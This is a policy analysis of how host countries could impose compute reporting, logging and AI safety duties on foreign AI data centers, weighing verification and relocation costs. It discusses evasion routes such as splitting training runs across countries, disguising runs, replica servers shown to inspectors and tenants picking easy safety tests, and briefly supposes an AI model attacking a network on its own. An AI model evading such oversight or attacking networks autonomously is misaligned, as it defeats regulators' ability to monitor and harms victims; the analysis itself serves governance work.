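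A British bill would bring data centers under the country's security regulations as an "essential service". Operators would have to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours, according to BCLP's *Data Centre Investment in the UK* (2026). These reports would cover attacks on the data center, so an operator would probably not have to report a customer's AI model attacking someone else's network while the data center itself ran normally.

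Energy reports can be used to estimate how many AI chips a site could be running, though that is not their purpose. For example, a site that reports using 876 gigawatt-hours in a year drew an average of 100 megawatts. With a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, its computers drew about 77 megawatts. If each AI chip and its share of the server uses 1.5 kilowatts, that is enough for roughly 51,000 chips.

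The estimate depends on the type of chip and how heavily it is used, and a site full of ordinary servers could use as much power. The energy report also does not show who the customers were, or whether they trained one large model or answered millions of small requests. But a government that receives these figures can at least tell which sites are large enough to ask about.

The security test in Britain's covenant goes a little further. Data centers should work with the national cybersecurity agency and share "relevant information" with the government. The covenant does not yet define that phrase, but officials might one day interpret it to include information about large training runs.

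### The conditions on American chips

The strictest reporting terms come from the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export advanced chips to most countries. A data center company could avoid applying for a license for each shipment by becoming an approved user.

An approved company had to keep meeting security standards modeled on those for cloud services that hold sensitive US government data, and report regularly on its chips. A company with the broadest kind of approval had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. To check those shares, officials needed to know how much computing power the company had and where. The reports would have gone to Washington,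 but host governments had no right to them.

Most of the rule never applied. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Industry had complained that such tight restrictions were counterproductive. No single scheme had replaced the rule by June 2026, when Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) described a collection of separate measures. The November 2026 rule for Thailand and four other countries added another.

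The Trump administration negotiated with Gulf countries one by one. In its May 2025 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones and prevent others from diverting American technology. It also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. This reverses the usual performance requirement, because the technology's home country, rather than the host, demands local investment in return for letting the technology go abroad.

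In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, the Emirati company behind the Stargate site, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department's announcement did not give details. Because these requirements come with the chips, they apply to G42 even though a host country's condition on foreign owners might not cover it.

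Export law also gives operators a reason to keep logs, even where no license requires them. A company can break the law by supplying controlled technology for a forbidden use if it had "reason to know" of that use. Morgan Lewis warns that a customer's signed assurance may not protect a company that ignored warning signs, and recommends monitoring customers' activity over time. An operator that follows this advice will have records of who used which machines, which is much of what a host's logging duty would require.

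Congress is considering a bill that would raise the maximum civil penalty from just under $375,000 per violation to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The bill would also give regulators more power over customers who use controlled chips remotely, which would affect any operator that rents out computing.

These terms aim mainly to keep rivals, above all China, from getting chips and advanced AI. The security standards make theft harder, which is also one purpose of a safety obligation. But a customer from a friendly country could train a dangerous model in a licensed data center without testing it, and neither the customer nor the operator would break these rules.

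A host could try to build on the American terms by asking operators for copies of records they already keep. This would be a small burden for operators, but the United States might object. Brookings lists a host government's legal power to make companies disclose data or change their operations as one of the risks of building AI data centers abroad. A host would need some of that power to enforce a logging duty, and it would probably have to agree with the United States on limits to what the host's officials could see.

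### Hosts that give up jurisdiction

Some hosts attract data centers by promising not to use their legal powers. Under a "digital embassy" arrangement, a government or company keeps data in another country under its own country's law, much as an embassy is protected from local police. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, ten years after cyberattacks exposed its dependence on online services. A data center in Luxembourg now holds copies of Estonia's population and land registers, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter it freely. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

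These were small sites that held government records. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign states apply their own rules to approved cloud services on its territory. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed to go much further with its draft Global AI Hub Law, which ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) describes. The law was still a draft in May 2026.

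The draft has three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign state uses the site under its own law. In an extended hub, an operator runs services under that state's law for itself or its users. In a virtual hub, a service provider hosts a customer's work under the law of a foreign state that the customer designates.

Safety obligations would be hardest to impose in the virtual hub. Two AI developers could rent machines in the same building under the laws of different countries, one with strict testing rules and the other with none. If Saudi officials later wanted both developers to keep logs, they might have to ask two foreign governments or change the law that had attracted the developers. Investors would see such a change as a broken promise, because the hubs are meant to let customers rely on foreign law.

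In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Bain published a framework for agreements of this kind. It calls for logging every request for access to the data, whether from the host government or anyone else, so that an independent body can review the requests. These logs protect the customer from the host, whereas a safety log would let the host or its partners trace what the customer did.

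The framework also recommends AI safety evaluations, with stricter ones for more sensitive work. It is only guidance, so the two governments would have to write the evaluations into their agreement. A host that gives up its jurisdiction can still negotiate for them while the other country wants the capacity and has not yet moved in.

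## What compute reporting, logging and safety duties would involve

A host government that keeps its jurisdiction over a data center still has to write rules that specify who must act, what they must count or record, who checks the results and what happens when someone cheats. These rules differ between reporting, logging and safety duties, mainly because the operator holds the records of computing capacity while the tenant controls the AI model.

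### Reporting clusters and training runs

The most detailed reporting duties so far came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It measured computing in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Heim and colleagues, who use the order as their main case, describe duties for three groups:

- Companies with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power.
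- Developers had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures and the results of their safety tests. For training mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³.
- Cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who trained a model of this size, under rules that the Commerce Department was still drafting in early 2024.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, one of 78 he rescinded that day, according to the law firm Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*.

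The thresholds now in force apply to developers. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train with more than 10²⁶, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Neither law requires data center operators to report to the host country. A host that wants such reports would have to write its own rule, and the revoked American order is the obvious model.

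An operator could usually spot a reportable run from its ordinary business records. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 can do in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume they average 35 percent of their top speed. Together they perform 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, the customer would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 14.3 million seconds, or 165 days, and would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ in under 17 days.

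The operator's invoices show how many chips the customer has and for how long. From these it can calculate the most computation the chips could have done at full speed, without needing the 35 percent figure. In this case that maximum passes 10²⁶ after 58 days. From then on the operator cannot rule out a reportable run, and it still has more than three months to ask the customer about it.

The example also shows a gap in the American order, which would have required a company to report the training run but not the cluster. At full speed, the 20,000 chips could perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a fifth of the order's reporting threshold for clusters. To learn of every cluster that could finish a 10²⁶-operation run within six months at 35 percent of top speed, a host would need a threshold of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly 18,000 such chips.

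Any such threshold goes out of date. Chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems are more than twice as fast as the H100, and 20,000 of them would finish the same run in about 73 days. The rule also has to state which arithmetic precision it counts, because the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Otherwise two operators with identical clusters could honestly report figures that differ by a factor of two.

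### What the operator cannot tell from capacity

Invoices show that a customer could have done a large training run, but the customer could also have used the same chips to train fifty small models or answer questions from the public. To tell these uses apart, the operator can look at chip activity and network traffic. In a large training run, the chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the internet.

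Researchers have trained software to recognize such patterns. One classifier that Heim and colleagues cite could distinguish AI jobs based on ten different model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data center. A 5 percent error rate, or about ten mistakes for every 200 customers checked, may also be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

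Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and checking the declaration against the technical data. Most customers would have no reason to lie, and the operator could concentrate on the few cases where the two disagree. A customer could try to disguise a training run by changing how it uses the machines, but this usually makes the run less efficient, which matters when the computing costs tens of millions of dollars.

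The thresholds also apply only to training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the European rule nor the revoked American one attached any duty to the computing used to run a finished model. Developers can now get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, so a model that stayed below the threshold in training may perform like one that passed it. A host could cover part of this gap by asking operators to report every customer above a certain capacity, whatever the use.

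### Checking the reports

Someone has to be able to detect false reports by operators. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess ten ways of checking compliance with American export controls, several of which would also suit a host country. In a compute provisioning audit, an auditor uses allocation logs and billing records to check how much capacity a cloud company gave each customer. Nobody yet uses these audits for export controls. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as medium and consider them fairly intrusive, because the auditor sees commercial records.

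They rate physical inspections as more effective, but more expensive and intrusive. Inspections can also fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group set out non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of equipment it had already shipped, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the machines run instead of only reading the labels.

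Reporting takes the operator little effort because it already has the figures, but the government needs staff who can assess them. Even the American export control agency struggles to enforce its rules, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would be enough. They recommend relying on accredited private auditors, which would also suit a small country with only two or three large sites, too few to keep its own team of specialists busy.

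Audits matter most when an AI company runs its own data center, because no independent operator can contradict its account. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protections, and learning from how regulators treat corporations that own banks.

### Splitting a run between countries

If two countries both require reports above 10²⁶ operations, the customer with 20,000 chips could rent half of them in each. Each site would then perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither government would receive a report. The customer could also train in the first country for 80 days, then move the half-finished model to the second and continue there.

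If one operator runs both sites, it can see the whole run, and the host could require it to count a customer's use across all its sites worldwide. If the customer uses two operators, neither sees all of it. Heim and colleagues think this is less of a problem than it looks if the threshold is slightly above the size of current training runs, because the next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning a run of 10²⁷ would have to divide it among more than ten operators to keep each one below the threshold, and few operators have capacity on that scale.

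This argument assumes that every large operator in the world has to report. A single host country cannot rely on it, because a developer can avoid the host's rule by keeping the local part of a run small and doing the rest in countries that don't require reports. Rahman estimates that a determined developer could pass the existing thresholds by using many small sites, though this would cost more than using one large data center.

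Reports on clusters are easier to verify than reports on training runs. Very large sites use so much power and land that grid data and satellite images reveal them, so a host can at least know what is on its territory. It could also require a report whenever a customer's computing capacity passes a certain speed, even if the total computation never reaches the reporting threshold, as Heim and colleagues propose. Two hosts that exchanged such reports would notice if the same customer rented 10,000 chips in each country in the same month.

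Countries that do not lead in AI could therefore contribute something the leaders cannot obtain alone. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries such as India and Singapore could influence how safely the most capable AI develops, partly because developers may train it in cloud data centers there.

### What goes into a log

A logging duty could cover three kinds of record, and much of the disagreement about logging comes from treating them as one.

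| Type of record | What it contains | Who normally has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Customer's name, owners, payment details, login addresses | Operator | A front company can hide the real customer |
| Capacity and timing | Number and type of machines, start and end times, network addresses, data sent in and out | Operator | Reveals little about the purpose |
| Content | Code, training data, questions to a model and its answers | Tenant | Highly confidential, and the operator normally cannot read it |

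This logging duty covers only identity, capacity and timing. Operators already keep most of these records, so the duty would mainly set a minimum period for keeping them, require protection against tampering and give officials a legal way to obtain them.

Suppose a hospital traces a cyberattack to a network address in a foreign data center. To identify which customer was using that address at that minute, investigators need a log of exactly when each machine passed from one customer to another. They also need the identity of the person or company behind the account, a list of the other machines that customer was renting, and a record of the outside networks to which those machines were sending data. With these records they can find the customer and other possible victims. To learn whether a person directed the attack or an AI model acted on its own, they need the customer's records of the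 model's instructions and actions.

The logs would be cheap to store. If the 20,000 chips sit in 2,500 servers and the operator logs one line per server per hour, it would write about 22 million lines a year. At 200 characters a line, that is 4.4 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. Detailed network records would take far more space. Securing the logs, checking who customers are, and answering officials' requests would cost more than storage.

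The usefulness of identity records depends on how customers are checked. A name and a credit card may be enough for someone renting a single machine. For the few customers who want thousands of chips, Heim and colleagues recommend checks closer to those banks run on high-risk clients, including finding out who ultimately owns the company. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as moderately effective. The checks work well before a sale, but the owner may change afterward.

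### Which logs companies could provide today

Ansari's September 2026 study rates 20 measures for overseeing AI models in use, based on the products and documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. For 15 of them, at least one large company already has the underlying technology in commercial use. These 15 include measuring the computing each request uses, linking requests to a customer account, recording the region that handled a request, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, and cutting off a customer's access.

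A second person rated seven of the 20 measures and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings are reasonably consistent. A more important limitation is that "deployable" refers only to the technology. Ansari found that the measures work if the company running the model cooperates and the user has modest skills, but that none is adequate against a company backed by a state's resources.

Most of these records belong to companies that offer access to AI models. An operator that only rents out machines has no logs of requests to a tenant's model, so a host country that wants them has to ask the tenant. The regional records show which region accepted and routed a request, but they do not prove where the chips that processed it were.

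By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days, and Google keeps its own for 90 days. Some OpenAI customers can arrange for the company to keep none. These periods suit companies that want to catch misuse quickly. If a host copied the 90-day period for its capacity logs, the operator in the earlier example could have deleted the records of the first 75 days of the training run by the time the run ended. A period of several years would be more useful, since victims may discover a theft long after it happened.

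### Confidentiality

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that customer identification conflicts with privacy law. The paper also expresses doubt that operators could legally and profitably monitor the content of customers' work on the scale required, even with technical safeguards for privacy.

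Heim and colleagues reply that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals, while the customers who matter here are a small number of large companies. This is persuasive if the duty applies only above a high threshold, but not for a rule like the 2024 US proposal, which would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small.

Capacity records can reveal some company secrets. If a rival learned that a developer began using 20,000 chips in March and stopped in August, it could estimate when the developer's next model would appear. Tenants may also distrust the host government, and this worry is not limited to a few governments. China requires its companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and the United States used its surveillance law in 2022 to obtain access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

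Leaving the logs with the operator until officials have a legal reason to see them partly addresses this concern, but the operator could tamper with them in the meantime. To make tampering detectable, the operator could send the government a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone later changed the log, the code would no longer match, so officials could detect the change without having read the log beforehand. This method would not catch an entry that was false from the start.

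A tenant may also be able to prove something about its work without disclosing the rest. Many recent AI chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the operator cannot read. The tenant runs a program there, and the chip signs a statement identifying the program and its result. A tenant could use this to prove what score a particular model got on a particular safety test while keeping the model secret.

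In 2024 Heim and colleagues noted that developers had not fully tested such methods in commercial use. Ansari now expects the methods to be ready for regulators in two to three years. Google already sells access to sealed machines, but none of the four companies offers sealed processing through the ordinary interface to its AI models. The method proves only which test the tenant ran, and a tenant could choose an easy one.

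Another check is to repeat part of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a procedure in which operators keep a register of the jobs they run, and a data center trusted by both sides reruns part of a job to confirm that it took place as declared. This gives stronger evidence than a log, but the tenant has to let that data center handle its code and data. A developer might accept that under a treaty between major powers, but would be unlikely to accept it at the request of a country where it only rents machines.

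### Safety duties and the tenant

The only safety duty the operator can help fulfill is securing AI models against theft. It guards the building, keeps customers' systems apart and protects the network, while the tenant controls its own accounts, passwords and staff. Heim and colleagues think a careful operator and tenant can stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a well-funded group working for a state. A host country could set a higher security standard for sites with the most valuable models, and inspectors could check much of it in person.

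Only the tenant can test a model, watch how it behaves and know when something has gone wrong. A host country with no power over the tenant can only require the operator to pass these duties on by contract. The operator would have to write certain promises into its contracts with large tenants. Before giving a tenant access to the machines, it would ask for evidence that the tenant had kept those promises, such as test results or proof that it had notified the authorities. If the tenant broke its promises, the operator would have to limit or end its access.

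Operators can already restrict a customer's computing capacity, and they routinely cut off customers who break their terms of service. But they can act only against the customer's account, because they usually cannot tell which model is running on which machine. If one of a customer's ten models lacked the required tests, the operator would have to restrict the customer's total capacity. It could also reduce that capacity while it investigated, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment.

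An operator that cuts off a tenant loses the income, perhaps from its largest customer, so it has a reason to accept weak evidence of compliance. It can confirm that a test report exists but cannot verify the results, because it has no access to the model. The host government usually cannot sue the tenant because the government is not a party to the contract. To get the operator to check properly, the host government would have to fine it for failing to do so, and would then have to define how much checking is enough.

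Penalties need to be proportionate to the stakes. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million. The 20,000 chips in the example would cost $500 million at the $25,000 per H100 that Rahman assumes, so the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of the price of the hardware. A developer would worry more about losing access to the machines halfway through a training run.

A tenant can also train a model in the host country and then copy it to another country, where the host's operator can no longer influence how the tenant uses it. Testing duties therefore have to apply before or during training to have much effect. Duties to monitor the model and report incidents would cover only copies that run in the host country.

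A host can reduce the burden by accepting documents that tenants already have to produce. A developer that has tested its model to comply with the European law, or reported on it under the Californian one, could give the operator the same documents. The host would learn little that the European and Californian authorities do not know, but developers could no longer skip the tests there.

### Whom a host can compel

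The host country's authority is territorial, so it can inspect the building, question local staff, fine the local subsidiary and, as a last resort, disconnect the electricity. It has much less authority over the parent company's records abroad, and none over a foreign tenant with no office, staff or assets in the country.

The operator is often foreign too. In the review by Richardson and colleagues, operators from the host country accounted for only 19 percent of the investment in projects with a reported AI use, though another 25 percent had no identified operator. In 26 countries, all the investment that the researchers could link to American or Chinese operators was linked to American ones, and in eight countries it was all linked to Chinese ones.

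A foreign operator also answers to its home government. American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and Chinese law imposes similar duties on Chinese companies. An operator could therefore face one order to give the host its logs and another to keep them secret. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on each government's power to enforce its order, the company's willingness to cooperate and any agreements between the two states.

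*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal control of a data center from operational control, the ability to observe its systems and act on them. A host country may have the legal right to an operator's logs while the only copy sits on a server in the operator's home country. The host would be better off requiring the operator to keep a local copy and name a person in the country who can produce it. The host could also ask to read the electricity and network meters directly, which would give it figures that do not pass through the operator's head office.

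Where privacy law forbids an operator from reporting on a customer to a foreign government, Heim and colleagues suggest that the operator report to the customer's own government, which could then share what the host needs. This would work between allies, but not when the customer's government backs the activity the host wants to know about.

### What a host can verify

The obligations differ in how easily a host can catch a false statement. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

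| Obligation | What officials can compare | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Report a large cluster | Site visits, electricity use, satellite images, delivery records | Replica or idle machines |
| Log capacity and timing | Bills, electricity use, network traffic | The operator falsifies several records at once |
| Report a large training run | The customer's declaration and its capacity | The customer splits the run between countries |
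| Log customers' identity | Company registers, payment records | Front companies |
| Secure models against theft | Inspections, test attacks | The thieves are better than the testers |
| Test and monitor models, report incidents | The tenant's own documents | The tenant controls nearly all the evidence |

For the obligations near the top, officials can use evidence from parties with no interest in helping the operator, such as the power company. Suppose the operator of the 20,000 chips claims that half of them sat idle all summer. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip and 30 percent overhead assumed earlier, the full cluster draws about 39 megawatts when busy, and idle chips use far less. Readings close to 39 megawatts all summer would contradict the claim, but readings of 25 megawatts would be inconclusive because power use does not rise exactly in proportion to the work done.

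Identity is harder to verify than capacity because officials have to look for evidence outside the data center, often in other countries' company registers. Inspectors can partly check security against theft by looking for locks on doors or hiring specialists to try to break in. But even if the specialists fail, a foreign intelligence service might succeed.

Incident reports come last because their absence means little. If a tenant reports nothing for two years, its models may have behaved well, or it may have missed a problem or chosen to keep quiet about one. The host can't tell which from the electricity meter or the operator's logs. The people most likely to know work for the tenant, often in another country, so a host that wants to hear from them has to offer a confidential way to report and protection they would trust from abroad.

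## When a condition would move a data center to another country

Even if a host can write these rules and check them, the operator may reject them and build somewhere else. The older cases showed that companies that want a country's minerals or customers accept conditions that exporters with a choice of sites can refuse. UNCTAD found that governments had the least bargaining power inside a common market, where a factory in one member country can supply all the others without paying tariffs.

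### Which data centers need a particular place

Some data centers serve local customers, as some factories do. A hospital that must keep its patient records in the country needs machines there, whatever duties the government attaches to them. An operator could avoid a logging duty only by giving up the hospital's business.

Some computing also needs to stay near its users because distance adds delay. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a server 1,000 kilometers away adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip, and one 10,000 kilometers away adds about 100. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will hardly notice an extra tenth of a second, but it might cause a robot on an assembly line to fail. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, say the delay is not significant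 for most AI use today, but they expect it to matter more as self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation spread.

Training a large model is more like making goods for export, because the developer can copy the finished model to another country and serve customers from there. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders," so the host of a training site has the same weak bargaining position that UNCTAD found in export manufacturing. There are exceptions. For example, Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that privacy rules such as the EU's might require a company to train at home if it uses consumers' confidential data.

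EU privacy law restricts moving personal data out of the Union but not between member states. A strict Dutch logging duty might therefore push a data center to Belgium rather than to Texas. The Union as a whole has the bargaining power of a large market, while each member has the weak position that UNCTAD describes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some developers have already turned from Germany to Belgium, though because of Germany's crowded grid rather than its rules.

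One site can do both kinds of work. Suppose a 100-megawatt data center uses 30 megawatts to serve local banks and hospitals and 70 to train models. If the host imposes a burdensome obligation on training, the operator can keep the 30 megawatts in place and move the other 70 to another country. The host would then lose the training, which is the part it most wanted to know about.

Even a developer that could in principle train anywhere has few places to build at any given time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new data centers wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and northern Virginia, five to seven in Britain, and under three in Malaysia and Italy. Companies can avoid this wait by burning gas on site, which may save a year or more, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Large transformers take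 more than two years to arrive in North America. The United States must also allow the developer to ship advanced chips to the country it chooses.

These shortages help any host that can offer power soon, at least until neighboring countries catch up or another customer takes the electricity.

### The cost of a condition and the cost of leaving

As a simple rule, the investor stays if the site's advantage over the next best one, plus the cost of switching, is greater than the cost of the condition. The condition's cost includes the paperwork, any delay, and any customers lost because of it.

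Most of the numbers in this section come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who built a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. They estimated its life-cycle value, which is its value to the owner over twelve years plus whatever it would still be worth at the end. In the United States this comes to roughly $10 billion. They then changed one thing at a time to see how much value the owner would lose.

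| Change to the US site | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |

Delay is expensive because the full site would earn nearly $200 million a month. A three-month delay postpones about $600 million of income, but the owner loses less than a third of that in value because most of the income still arrives later. These estimates depend on high chip rental prices, which may not last, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the overall pattern more than any single figure.

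If reporting, logging and audits cost the operator $5 million a year, they would cost $60 million over twelve years, or 0.6 percent of the site's value. The $5 million is an assumption, but a fairly high one for an operator that already keeps most of the records. A three-month delay costs as much as 36 years of the compliance program.

The gap is larger if the company has already bought its chips. At the capital cost Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE, 100 megawatts would cost about $3.8 billion. If 80 percent of that pays for computing equipment that lasts four years, the rest pays for buildings and power systems that last fifteen, and financing costs 5 percent a year, the owner's capital costs are about $1 billion a year. Three months with the chips in a warehouse would cost about $250 million, as much as 50 years of the $5 million-a-year program. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction,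 so the lower figure is more typical. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect idle chips to become more common as operators commit to fixed delivery schedules.

A condition can also drive away customers. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises the site's value by 8.5 percent, because most of the costs stay the same. If the same ratio holds for losses, losing 1 percent of revenue would lower the value by 1.7 percent, or $170 million. Losing a single tenant that does not want to appear in the logs could therefore cost the operator more than all the record-keeping.

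If a site is worth $150 million more to a company than the next best one, and switching would cost another $50 million in new surveys, designs and deposits, the company will accept a condition that costs it less than $200 million.

| Condition | Paperwork | Delay | Lost customers | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and logs, set up during construction | $60m | 0 | 0 | $60m | Stays |
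| The same, with a three-month wait for approval | $60m | $178m | 0 | $238m | Moves |
| The same, with no wait, but 1 percent of revenue leaves | $60m | 0 | $170m | $230m | Moves |
| The same, with approval three months faster than before | $60m | −$178m | 0 | −$118m | Stays |

The duty is identical in all four rows. The company leaves if officials take three months to approve its plans, but if they save it three months, it is better off than with no duty. A host that can speed up a grid connection or a permit therefore has far more to offer than the duty costs. India could instead bargain with its tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save the owner of an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. That is a hundred times the annual cost of the program, but Indian taxpayers would pay for the tax holiday.

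The $5 million cost would be a much heavier burden on a small site. If value rises in proportion to power, a 5-megawatt data center is worth $500 million, and the same program would cost 12 percent of that, compared with 0.06 percent for a one-gigawatt site. A small operator would need less elaborate audits, but it would still have good reason to ask for an exemption.

### How large the advantages are

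The $150 million advantage in the example is invented, but the gaps between real countries are similar in scale. In the model, the United Arab Emirates comes first, with a site worth about 3.5 percent, or $350 million, more than an American one. That is roughly what a six-month delay costs. The United States is second, and sites in Finland, Canada and India are worth at most about half a billion dollars less than an American one. If a slow approval process delayed American projects by a year, the United States would fall to fifth, behind all four countries.

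The Emirates' lead comes from speed. A project there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, against 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that the total cost of building and running a site of the same size is similar in the Emirates and the United States. It did not account for differences in how long a very large site takes to connect to the grid. GovAI suggests that companies may be interested in the Emirates because of subsidies, a wish to hedge against American delays, or business opportunities that follow an investment.

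Events unrelated to conditions can eliminate such a lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues exclude the effects of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran from their baseline. If the war delayed Emirati projects by six months and raised shipping and insurance costs, a site there would be worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. With a year's delay and higher costs, the Emirates would drop to sixth place.

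Germany ranked last of the ten countries, yet companies still build there. Companies that could build anywhere would probably have chosen a faster country, so those that chose Germany presumably need to serve German customers or process data locally. A country that ranks poorly may therefore have a good deal of power over the few investors it gets.

The cost of switching also rises as a project advances. At the planning stage, a company loses little more than what it spent on surveys and deposits. But if it abandoned a British site six months from completion and started again in the United States, the new site would take about 24 months, so revenue would start 18 months late. In the model, that delay would cost around $877 million, on top of whatever the company had spent in Britain. The company would now accept a duty that would have made it move abroad two years earlier.

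### Singapore, the Netherlands and Ireland

Governments have not yet tested whether a compute reporting duty would move data centers to another country, but several have restricted data centers for other reasons, and companies' reactions show how easily capacity moves.

Singapore already had more than 1,000 megawatts of data centers when it stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity. It ended the pause in 2022 and the next year awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, went from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 by 2024, according to industry counts that include sites under construction or planned. Johor is close enough to serve Singapore's customers with almost no extra delay.

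The growth in Johor is many times larger than anything Singapore was likely to approve, so the pause cannot explain all of it. Land and power were cheaper in Malaysia, and demand for AI grew rapidly in the same years. *算力即控制权* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that Chinese operators began to expand in Southeast Asia in 2021 and built very large campuses in Singapore, Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. Many of them might have chosen Johor even without the pause. Still, the case shows that a host with a cheaper neighbor a few kilometers away can lose much capacity when it refuses to approve more.

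Singapore required applicants for 80 megawatts of data center capacity to meet a strict energy-efficiency standard, and large companies, including Microsoft, competed for the space. They accepted the standard because capacity in Singapore was scarce and some of their customers wanted it there.

Since 2022 the Dutch government has barred most new data centers of 70 megawatts or more, although it allows them in two areas in the north of the country. Meta had planned a site of about 200 megawatts at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, and dropped it that year after national politicians turned against it. One cancelled project is little evidence of where the capacity went, and the Netherlands would have lost some large sites even without the limit because grid queues run up to ten years. Companies can also stay under the threshold by building several sites of 60 megawatts each, and they could avoid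 a reporting duty based on building size in the same way.

From 2021, Ireland's electricity regulator tightened the conditions for connecting data centers, and the grid operator in effect stopped offering new connections around Dublin. Data centers' electricity use still rose from about 4,000 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to about 7,000 in 2024, according to Ireland's statistics office. Their average draw rose from about 455 megawatts to about 795. The growth came largely from sites that already had contracts, so any loss of investment would show up years later, as projects missing from the Irish figures.

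All three governments limited how much companies could build, and none of them asked for reports on computing. The three cases are therefore better evidence of how close the alternatives were than of how many investors a modest duty would drive away.

Lawyers who advise investors believe that restrictions redirect money. One of them, Laurent Bougard of Freshfields, said that capital naturally flows to more open places when a country restricts certain investors. He was talking about foreign investment screening, which can keep an investor out entirely, whereas an operator that only has to keep logs is still allowed to invest.

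### Finland stops work on two Google sites

Finland is a more direct test because its government enforced a condition instead of limiting capacity. On September 9, 2026, Google announced a €13 billion plan that included new data centers in Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala and an expansion of its existing site in Hamina. On October 6, a Finnish supervisory authority ordered the company responsible for the Muhos and Kajaani sites to stop clearing trees, stripping topsoil and building roads until it had completed the environmental assessments the law requires. Contractors had begun clearing trees in March and felled an estimated 250,000 (Hong, 2026, *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers*).

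Google had argued that forestry law allowed the work. After the order to halt work, it said it would follow the authorities' instructions, according to Xinhua's *Finnish authority halts work at Google data center sites over environmental assessment* (2026). Finland's environment minister said that foreign and domestic companies had to obey the same law and that the international company was ultimately responsible for its subcontractors.

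Google's reaction fits the stay-or-move rule. Finland ranks just behind the Emirates and the United States in the Carnegie model because it has cheap wind power and runs several permit reviews at once. The authority expected the assessments to be finished later that year, so the delay was short, and it held up earthworks rather than leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Google would have lost far more by starting again in another country.

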